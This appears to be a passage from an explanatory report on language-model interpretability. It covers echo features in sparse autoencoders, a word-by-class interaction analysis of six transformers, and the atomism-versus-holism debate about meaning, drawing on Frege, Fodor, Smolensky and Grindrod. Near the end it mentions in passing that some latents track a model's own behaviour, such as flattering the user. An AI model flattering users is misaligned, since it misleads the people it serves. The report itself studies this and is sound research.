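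The balance between the mechanisms changed with the length of the text. When the researchers inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. So a correct description of how the model connects Ann with pie has to include where they occur in the list and how much text surrounds them, which labels for "Ann" and "pie" leave out.

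### How binding could mislead dictionary methods

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, warned that sparse autoencoders could misrepresent a model that binds features together. Suppose attention adds information about the previous token to the current one, after multiplying it by a fixed matrix A:

new activation = x + Ay

Here x contains the features of the current token and y those of the previous one. If v is the direction for "coffee", the feature appears along v when it comes from the current token and along Av when it comes from the previous one. A sparse autoencoder would probably learn a separate latent for each direction. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo features". With 1,000 original features, the autoencoder would need 2,000 latents, and nothing in its dictionary would show that they come in pairs.

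Echo features could also make a direction better for detecting a concept than for producing it. Suppose researchers train a probe for toxic text on activations at the last word of each prompt, which is often a harmless word such as "the". The probe might learn the direction for the echo of an earlier toxic word. If the model's next word depends more on the original direction, steering with the echo direction would have little effect.

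Combining features by multiplication could create even more directions, since 1,000 features have a million ordered pairs. Most pairs would be too rare for a dictionary to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each get a latent while "inspiring architecture" doesn't. Binding marks could also be hard for a dictionary to find, because they only need to differ from one another within a text and may not form a consistent pattern across texts.

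They presented all this as conjecture and listed experiments that could test it. Later research has confirmed some of the symptoms but not the proposed cause. Good detectors can be poor at steering, but overlap between signals could also explain this. Narrow latents such as "blue square" are ambiguous evidence because the sparsity penalty can also produce them.

A single matrix that turns many latents in a language model's dictionary into their echoes would be clearer evidence. The shared vectors in OthelloGPT are a step toward this, but the researchers chose which squares and states the probe was trained to detect. Artificial data could provide a cleaner test. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on sums of 10 to 100 known features to examine how latents behave when several features are active together. Adding a transformed copy of each feature to such data would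 show whether the autoencoders learn echoes.

### Separating a word from its grammatical class

Another way to study combinations is to measure how much of a representation its parts leave unexplained. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and split every average into four components:

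M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here M(i, c) is the average activation for word i in class c, and μ is the overall average. The word component α(i) is the same whether "walk" is a noun or a verb. The class component β(c) is the same for every verb. The interaction γ(i, c) is the remainder, which is specific to "walk" as a verb.

For example, one entry of the activation might have these averages:

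| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| "run" | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The component for "walk" is 4 − 5 = −1, and the component for verbs is 7 − 5 = 2. Adding these to the overall average gives a prediction of 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 7, so the interaction is 1.

Because the interaction is a remainder, it could also include chance differences between the sentences in which the words occur. To prevent this, Houghton and colleagues split the sentences into two halves, calculated the components separately for each, and counted only what the halves had in common. They checked the method on artificial representations with known components. When the interaction made up 10% of the total, the method typically measured 10.1%. When there was no interaction, it detected one in about 5% of cases, the expected false-alarm rate.

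They then trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 words and four classes. In some of these languages, the word and the class contributed separately to the score of each possible next token, with no interaction. Networks with ReLU neurons often developed an interaction anyway. It was tiny, typically 0.6% of the total in the widest networks, but the method detected it in 45% of runs. Networks without a nonlinear function can't develop an interaction from such a language. So an interaction in a trained model doesn't necessarily reflect anything irregular in the language it learned.

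### The interaction in six language models

Houghton and colleagues applied the same method to six transformers with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three came from the Pythia family, and three were trained on much less text, meant to resemble what children encounter. They used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table gives the range across the six models at the deepest layer.

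| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–84% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

Every model had an interaction in both comparisons. It was less than 1% before the first layer and grew with depth. Some growth is expected, since a model can't distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb until attention has brought in the earlier words.

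The percentages in the table exclude variation between sentences within the same class. Of all the variation in the activations, the word explained 19% to 38%, the class 1% to 3% and their interaction 2% to 8%. More than half depended on the particular sentence.

Nouns and verbs tend to follow different words, so the interaction might just be information carried over from the preceding text. To test this, the researchers trained a linear map on words outside the study to predict each token's activation from the preceding token's activation. At the deepest layer, this map predicted only 8% to 21% of the interaction, and a nonlinear map predicted almost the same amount.

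Houghton and colleagues conclude that most of the interaction is specific to the word itself. But the token "walk" is the same in both classes, and these models process text from left to right, so any difference between its uses must come from the earlier text. The check rules out the possibility that this text adds much the same information to whatever word comes next. The interaction seems to arise when the model combines the earlier text with a particular word.

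A probe could also tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses after the researchers removed the direction that all nouns or all verbs share. In the largest models, its accuracy was 90% to 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 80% to 84% for subjects and objects. But the probe worked on activations from individual sentences, so it could have used other traces of the context as well as the interaction.

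### Whether an interaction is specific to one combination

These results support a description with both reusable parts and a part that depends on the combination. The word and class components are nearly perpendicular, so removing the class direction would leave more than 99% of the word component intact. The interaction overlaps with both components, so removing them also removes 7% to 24% of the interaction.

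The interaction needn't be a special fact about each word, however, because a general rule can also produce one. In the tensor-product example, the matrix for "dog as agent" is (1 0 / 0 0). The same decomposition, with roles in place of classes, gives

- overall average: (0.25 0.25 / 0.25 0.25)
- word component: (0.25 0.25 / −0.25 −0.25)
- role component: (0.25 −0.25 / 0.25 −0.25)
- interaction: (0.25 −0.25 / −0.25 0.25)

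The interaction makes up a third of the total, excluding the overall average, even though the same rule builds every combination. Houghton and colleagues call the interaction "idiosyncratic", but their method can't distinguish a stored exception from the result of such a rule. Researchers could test which it is by using some of the words to learn how to predict the interaction from the word component, then checking the predictions on the remaining words. If the predictions worked, the model would be combining words and classes systematically. If they failed, the interaction would be more likely to hold information specific to each word.

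It is also unclear how much the models use the interaction. Its share was about the same after the researchers converted the final activations into logits, so it does affect the scores of possible next tokens. But it could mostly affect the scores of tokens that are very unlikely to come next. Houghton and colleagues didn't alter the interaction, whereas Feng and Steinhardt did alter their binding marks. A comparable experiment would give "walk" as a verb the interaction it has as a noun, then check whether the model continues the sentence differently.

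## Whether meaning lies in the parts or in their relations

Most of a model's activation for "walk" as a verb comes from parts it shares with other words and other verbs, but some of it is specific to that combination. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether meaning has such parts. Atomists think each word has its own meaning and would keep it if the rest of the language changed, while holists think a word's relations to other words determine its meaning. A dictionary of labelled latents fits atomism more easily, since a reader can understand one entry without knowing the others.

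### Two principles from Frege

Each side can appeal to the logician Gottlob Frege. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he resolved to ask what a word means only in the context of a sentence, never in isolation. Philosophers call this the context principle, and it helped him analyze numbers. Someone who asks what "two" stands for by itself may look for a mental image and find nothing suitable, but can easily see what the word does in "Mars has two moons".

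The other principle is compositionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* calls a system of symbols compositional if the meaning of every complex expression depends only on its grammatical structure and the meanings of its simple parts. Werning (2012) quotes Frege's classic argument for a similar principle. Frege argues that a few syllables can express a vast number of thoughts, which would be impossible if thoughts had no parts corresponding to the parts of sentences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* lists similar modern arguments from productivity (people can produce countless sentences from a limited vocabulary) and systematicity (anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John"). Szabo (2008) nonetheless considers the case for compositionality "surprisingly weak" and recommends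 treating it as one bold hypothesis among others.

The principles conflict if both are claims about what comes first, the word's meaning or the sentence's. They don't conflict if the context principle means only that a word's meaning is whatever it contributes to sentences. For a simple illustration, let the meaning of a phrase be a number, the sum of one number for the adjective and one for the noun:

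| | cup | car |
|---|---|---|
| red | 5 | 7 |
| blue | 6 | 8 |

The words could have the values red 1, blue 2, cup 4 and car 6, or equally red 3, blue 4, cup 2 and car 4, because both sets give every phrase the same total. Each phrase is built from its parts, as compositionality requires, but the phrases determine only that "blue" is 1 more than "red" and "car" is 2 more than "cup". If "red" has a value of its own, something other than the phrases must determine it.

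In a compositional language, earlier conversation can affect a sentence's meaning only by changing what its words mean. For example, if two people have agreed that "coffee" means cash, sentences containing the word change meaning too. But if a word could take on a new meaning in every sentence, compositionality would rule nothing out, so the principle is informative only if words keep their meanings across many sentences. This matters in practice for transformers, because attention changes each token's activation based on the text before it.

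### Atoms, molecules and webs

Compositionality doesn't explain how the simple parts get their meanings. Block (1996) distinguishes three views in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, and the table shows each one applied to the word "chase".

| View | What gives "chase" its meaning |
|---|---|
| Atomism | Something that involves no other words, such as a link between the word and chasing |
| Molecularism | A few connections, for example to "try" and "catch" |
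| Holism | Its place in a whole web of sentences or beliefs |

Much of the case for holism comes from W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine argued that we test beliefs against experience together rather than one by one, since a failed prediction shows that some belief is wrong but not which one. He also argued that nobody had found a non-circular way to separate statements true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", from those true because of how the world is.

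The second argument is a problem for molecularists, who have to say which connections belong to the meaning of "chase" and which only reflect beliefs about chasing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* describes a familiar criticism that anyone who gives up atomism will therefore find it hard to avoid holism. It adds that philosophers have become more optimistic about drawing such a distinction.

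Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). On the holist view, the meaning of "coffee" depends on everything a person believes about coffee. If one person thinks it prevents sleep and another doesn't, they mean different things by the word, so they aren't really disagreeing. Someone who learns a new fact about coffee can no longer think their earlier thoughts about it. A holist can reply that the two meanings only need to be similar. Fodor and Lepore ask what makes them similar. Answering that the two people share most of their beliefs about coffee assumes that they can have the same beliefs, which holism made doubtful.

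They also argue from compositionality. Someone may think brown cows are dangerous without thinking that cows or brown things in general are. So the inferences people draw from "brown cow" don't follow from those they draw from "brown" and from "cow". They conclude that if meanings are compositional and these inferences aren't, meanings can't consist of inferences. A holist can answer that the complete role of "brown" includes the inferences it supports when combined with "cow". This keeps meaning compositional, but it puts facts about the combination into the meaning of the part.

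Atomists need their own account of meaning. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, list "meaning is information" among the assumptions of Fodor's later book *Concepts*. Roughly, a symbol in the mind means coffee because coffee reliably causes it, whatever else the person believes, so people who disagree about coffee can still share the concept. But a coffin may cause the symbol by mistake, and then the symbol seems to mean "coffee or coffin". Fodor's solution is that a mistaken response depends on the correct one but not the other way round. By this standard, the Llama latent labelled "references to coffee", which was active on the token "coff", stands for "coff". The same letters cause both responses, so its response to "coffin" doesn't depend on its response to "coffee".

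Even Fodor doesn't explain meaning entirely by links with the world. Stainton and Viger also list his assumption that something in the head distinguishes concepts that apply to exactly the same things, such as "water" and "H₂O". Holists can ask whether that something consists of relations to other concepts. *Reference and Naturalism* similarly challenges Fodor by examining how well his alternative works without holism.

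### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

The dispute reached neural networks in the 1980s. At a conference in 1984, Zenon Pylyshyn, who doubted that such networks could explain thought, suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Smolensky worked through the suggestion for an imaginary network whose units stand for simple properties.

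| Property | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee only as it appears in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee, a coffee tree or a man with coffee would give other patterns. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" depends on both the coffee and the cup, so it is an interaction in the sense of the toy functions at the start of the report.

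Smolensky says the coffee patterns have a family resemblance. They aren't identical, but what they have in common explains why the network treats them alike. In a written sentence, the context of "coffee" is the words around it, while in Smolensky's network the context also changes the symbol itself.

A defender of features could say that the real coffee feature is whatever all the coffee patterns share, and that the rest belongs to other features, such as "hot liquid". This works only if all the patterns share something, and they may not. Like members of a family, the first may share one property with the second, and the second a different one with the third, without any property common to all.

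Fodor and Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a system capable of thought must meet two conditions, which Aydede summarises in *Language of Thought* (1997). Complex representations must be built from simpler ones in a way that determines their content, and the system's operations must respond to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn then argue that a network that can't explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by meeting the two conditions merely shows how to build a traditional symbol system out of neurons. McLaughlin restates this dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009). Smolensky replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applies only to networks with one unit per concept, since a distributed pattern of activity can have parts.

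Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, raise a further objection to the tensor products that Smolensky later used to combine roles and fillers. They require a true constituent to be present whenever the whole is, as "dog" is whenever someone writes "dog bites man". When a network adds the matrices for the dog and the man, neither remains as a separate item. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that something absent can't cause anything, so the network's operations can't respond to either constituent. Smolensky claimed that vectors encoding traditional sentence trees had solved the problem in principle, but Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, replied that they still hadn't.

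Tim van Gelder, whom Aydede discusses, thinks a representation can have parts without containing them as separate items, and that this is a real alternative to traditional symbols. Aydede disagrees, because he thinks any system that meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions has a language of thought, however it stores the parts. He also disagrees with Fodor and McLaughlin. He thinks it was an open empirical question whether a network could meet the second condition without separate parts, and that they assumed the answer without arguing for it.

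Experiments on language models show that one term in a sum can have a specific and predictable effect. The marks that Feng and Steinhardt found on names and countries are only terms in the sums that make up activations, yet swapping them made the model assign people to the wrong countries. Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that the whole activation caused the result, and that the researchers simply replaced it with another. Transformers are also not a clean test of whether meaning lies in parts or relations, because they keep a separate activation for every token. "Alice" and "France" remain separate items in the prompt, but the earlier text also changes the activation at each one.

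### Comparing two spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought neural networks supported a different theory of meaning, in which a concept is a position in a space. The firing rates of n nerve fibres define a point in an n-dimensional space. Taste, for example, has four channels, so each taste is a point in four dimensions, and similar tastes lie close together. On this theory, "coffee" would mean what it does because it lies near "tea" and far from "gravel".

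Fodor and Lepore asked when two people's spaces of meaning count as the same. The dimensions would have to match, but to know that one person's third dimension means the same as another's fifth, we would already need to know when two meanings are the same. The problem is worse for neural networks, since two networks may have different numbers of neurons.

Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell answered in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) by comparing distances within each space instead of matching dimensions. Suppose two networks have these activations:

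| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| tea | (0, 3) | (1, 2, 6) |
| gravel | (6, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |

Suppose two networks, A and B, both represent the words coffee, tea and gravel, but no neuron in A responds to the three words in the same way as a neuron in B. The distances between the words' activation patterns can still be the same in both networks, with coffee 3 from tea and 6 from gravel, and tea 6.71 from gravel. Correlating the two lists of distances measures how similarly the networks arrange the same things. Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that had learned to name colours, and found similar arrangements even when the networks received the colours in different codes. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, use the same idea to compare brains with computer models, where researchers can't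 match single units either.

The method lets holists measure similarity without first counting shared beliefs, but it answers only part of the objection. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations don't address people with very different histories. Someone who grew up on a coffee farm may place coffee near "harvest" and someone else may place it near "office", so the distances will differ even if both people mean the same drink.

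Atomists can also point out that the method pairs A's coffee with B's coffee because both are responses to the same input, so a link to something outside the network has already determined which point is which. Distances alone may not determine this. If every other point were as far from coffee as from tea, swapping the two would leave every distance unchanged. *Anxiety about the internal* raises a related problem. A thought can be true or false, but similarity between patterns doesn't determine what would make it true.

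A shared arrangement is also limited evidence that two systems work alike. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, note that the distances leave out what individual neurons do. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how comparing systems this way can lead to wrong conclusions about their mechanisms.

### From word vectors to features

Grindrod continues this dispute with an argument about sparse autoencoders, asking what view of meaning language models suggest without claiming that their success proves that view right.

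The argument starts with Word2vec, an early and much smaller kind of language model that learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. It represents each word as a vector of about 300 numbers, a point in a space where words with similar meanings end up close together. The individual numbers have no clear interpretation, and nothing links a word directly to the thing it names. The space seems to capture how words relate to one another, which suggests holism. Transformers give each occurrence of a word its own vector but keep this kind of space.

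Fodor and Lepore's question arises again here, since two words can be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod and two co-authors answer that no single space defines meaning, and that each space represents, more or less well, a network in which words with similar meanings have stronger connections. Two spaces represent a word similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the spaces have different dimensions.

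Latents suggest instead that "king" may mean what it does because its vector contains features such as "royal" and "masculine", and that it may lie near "queen" because they share some of these features. The well-known result that king − man + woman is close to "queen" fits this idea. The effect of context could fit it too. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove the feature "ferocious" from the vector for "lion" and add "cuddly".

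A small example shows why closeness alone can't decide between the two views. Give each word three coordinates, for royal, male and adult:

king = (1, 1, 1), queen = (1, 0, 1), boy = (0, 1, 0)

Suppose the words king, queen and boy are points on three axes: royal, male and adult. King is 1 from queen and 1.41 from boy, and queen is 1.73 from boy. A holist would say that these distances give the words their meanings, while a compositional theorist would say that the distances follow from the coordinates. If all the points are rotated together, the distances stay the same but each coordinate becomes a mixture of royal, male and adult. The compositional theorist therefore has to show that some axes are special. Leask and colleagues' failure to find a unique list of latents is evidence against special axes, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found recurring directions in embeddings, which is evidence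 for them.

### Cutting up a word

Grindrod argues that features need not be parts of meaning just because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding them up. In Grindrod's analogy, someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and someone could rebuild the words by combining them. But the columns would be parts of the printed words, and would reveal nothing about what the words mean. In the same way, rebuilding an activation from features shows only that the features are parts of the activation.

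The analogy refutes the inference, but there is more reason to think that latents carry meaning than that strips of paper do. People can often interpret latents, as Grindrod accepts, and changing one sometimes alters the output in a way that fits its label, as when amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent makes a model mention the bridge.

Grindrod next looks at the latents, starting with those active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* about growing grim. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary for their one-layer model, only four latents are noticeably active on the word. Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clean, which should favour the compositional view.

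| What the latent responds to | Activation, share of maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" and its forms | 45% |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Physical verbs, often involving parts of the body | 8% |

All four fit the word's use in the sentence. But the first latent already covers most of what "growing" means, and the others add its ending and its surroundings. This looks more like a description of an occurrence of the word than a definition, in the way that "try to catch" defines "chase". (The percentages don't measure how much each latent contributes, because each is relative to the latent's own maximum.)

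Fodor's earlier arguments against definitions apply here too. Few words have good definitions apart from standard examples like "bachelor", and there is little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then combine them into complex ones. Grindrod thinks features could help with the shortage of good definitions. Traditional definitions either include a part or leave it out, whereas a vector can contain a feature to some degree, which may describe ordinary words better. Features learned from huge amounts of text would also be a new kind of evidence, though the lack of support from psychology would still need explaining.

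The residuum problem is another of these arguments. Everything red is coloured, so "colour" seems to be part of the meaning of "red". Fodor asks what remains of that meaning when we take "colour" away. The remainder would have to distinguish red from other colours without being about colour, and no such meaning seems possible. If the remainder already picks out red things, "colour" was redundant. The problem is worse for features that come in degrees, because "king" could have half its usual amount of "royal". Grindrod leaves the problem open.

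In a vector space, subtracting a direction for "colour" from one for "red" leaves a remainder that is also a direction, and a model could use it whether or not it corresponds to anything people can think. But the vectors don't determine how much of "colour" to subtract. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory leaves the same ambiguity in the direction for "Lily". A compositional theorist can therefore allow meanings that people can't think as steps in a calculation, but needs evidence from later layers to say which remainder the model uses.

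### Whether a sample of latents can settle it

Grindrod examines 25 random latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents each, taking five from each of five layers. Their labels include salt, roofs, sports injuries, the keyword "namespace" in computer code, and pilots' qualifications. These don't look like basic meanings from which a model could build all the others. A second sample of 25, from a Matryoshka dictionary, doesn't look much more promising, although the Matryoshka design favours general latents. Grindrod also points out that a dictionary with tens of millions of latents has far more entries than there are words, so nothing in its training favours fundamental meanings.

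The samples are good evidence that these dictionaries don't consist mainly of basic meanings, but they can't show that basic meanings are absent. If one latent in twenty were basic, a random sample of 25 would have a 28% chance of containing none. A dictionary of 16,000 latents would then have 800 basic ones, which might be enough for a basic vocabulary. Some of the automatic labels may also be wrong or too narrow.

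Conclusions about dictionaries that nobody has built are even harder to draw. Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild activations from few latents, which can produce both absorption and composites such as "blue square". Grindrod agrees that sparsity is an imperfect guide to meaning and that engineers may fix some of these faults. Matryoshka dictionaries have already reduced absorption sharply. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that features aren't currently plausible as parts of meaning, but to claim that no dictionary could contain such parts, one would need an argument about the model rather than its present dictionaries. Compositional theorists still have to produce a dictionary that explains the meanings of words it wasn't designed for.

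### Latents as neighbours of words

Grindrod suggests that if latents aren't more basic than words, they are meaningful units of the same kind. A "Texas" latent and the word "Texas" would belong to the same network of similarities. The main difference is that the model stores a vector for the word, while researchers have to find the latent. Templeton and colleagues observed that latents with related meanings tend to have similar directions, which fits this suggestion. On this view, holism is compatible with everything researchers have discovered about latents.

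But while researchers can compare the neighbours of "coffee" in two models by looking up the same spelling in both, latents in two dictionaries have no shared names. Bricken and colleagues matched their two Arabic latents by checking whether they were active on the same texts. As with Laakso and Cottrell's colours, this pairs units by what they respond to, and atomists can say that this is also what gives the units their meaning. Holists can reply that a way of identifying a unit needn't be what gives it its meaning, just as people can recognise a chess bishop by its shape although its role in the game makes it a bishop.

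Grindrod worries instead about whether the features are countable. In a continuous space, a third direction lies between any two, so there seem to be infinitely many possible features, too many for a network of separate nodes. In response, Grindrod proposes that most directions mean nothing. For example, we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose latents lie close together in Claude.

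Grindrod needs gaps between meaningful directions, and countability doesn't guarantee them, because fractions are countable and there is always another fraction between any two. Some concepts may not have such gaps. For example, the temperatures that Bhalla and colleagues studied in Llama lie along a curve, and the points in between clearly mean something. Grindrod allows for exceptions such as "tall". A holist could also give up the network of separate nodes and say that meaning depends on distances in a continuous space, as Churchland did. That would cover temperatures, but the holist would then need another explanation of why the point between salt and air conditioning means nothing.

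### Words, states and explanations

In this debate, it is easy to confuse claims about what words mean in a language such as English, claims about what a model's internal states represent, and claims about which explanation of the model is useful. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

Meaning could be atomistic in English but holistic in language models. The word "coffee" might mean coffee because of how speakers interact with the drink, while a model trained only on text might learn little more than how the word relates to other words. Some philosophers conclude from this that a model's representations lack a proper connection to the world. Rapaport, by contrast, argues in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that a symbol's role in a complete system of symbols is enough for meaning. So whether a coffee latent means coffee depends partly on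 which theory of meaning is correct, and experiments on the model cannot settle that.

Evidence that a latent's effects vary has a similar limit. In the toy function |a − b|, part a can reliably indicate coffee even though its effect on the output reverses when b changes. Hoang and colleagues found that latents rarely have one consistent effect. This finding bears on meaning if a state's meaning is its role in the system, but not if meaning is determined by what causes the state, as atomists like Fodor hold. The direction that reversed in Gemma is harder for both views to explain, because both what it tracks and what it does are in dispute.

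Experiments can still test whether a model's states behave as each theory predicts. Researchers could train a model further on false claims about coffee, such as that it comes from seaweed, and then apply the original dictionary. Atomists would expect the coffee latent to keep responding to mentions of coffee while the model's inferences change. If the latent stopped picking out coffee, or if many unrelated latents also shifted, the model would fit the holist view better. That result would apply to the model's states, and the meaning of "coffee" in English could stay the same.

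The usefulness of an explanation depends even less on whether meaning is atomistic or holistic. Someone who thinks meaning is holistic can use a list of latents as a convenient way to divide up a model, without believing that meaning itself comes in separate parts. An atomist can agree that a list of correctly labelled parts explains very little without an account of how they combine. Grindrod observes that the way researchers build dictionaries, with a separate label for each latent and little about how latents relate, suggests atomism. But that is a choice about how to describe a model, and attribution graphs describe the same latents through their connections.

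Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that explanations of AI systems should often use larger units than features. People usually explain one another in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that it is hot outside. Chalmers thinks these attitudes will probably be central to understanding AI as well. He challenges the field to build "thought logging" systems, which would record all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time, and assesses probes, sparse autoencoders and philosophical theories of mental content as ways to do this.

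A list of active latents falls well short of such a log. Unlike binding marks and tensor products, it doesn't record which thing has which role. It also leaves out the model's attitude to a proposition. A model can represent the proposition that it is conscious because it accepts it, because a user has just asserted it, or because it is playing a character who believes it. According to Grindrod, Chalmers also notes that many latents aren't concepts of the kind philosophers discuss, since they track grammar, parts of words or the model's own behaviour, such as flattering the user.

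Chalmers's project needs compositionality more than atomism. Researchers could log that a model believes Dallas is in Texas if they could identify the parts of that belief, how they combine and what the model does with the result, even if the "Texas" part has its meaning only through its relations to other states. Holism would make the log harder to check, because researchers would have to test the model on related questions, such as whether someone who has left Texas can still be in Dallas, to tell whether it holds the belief or has only memorised the sentence.
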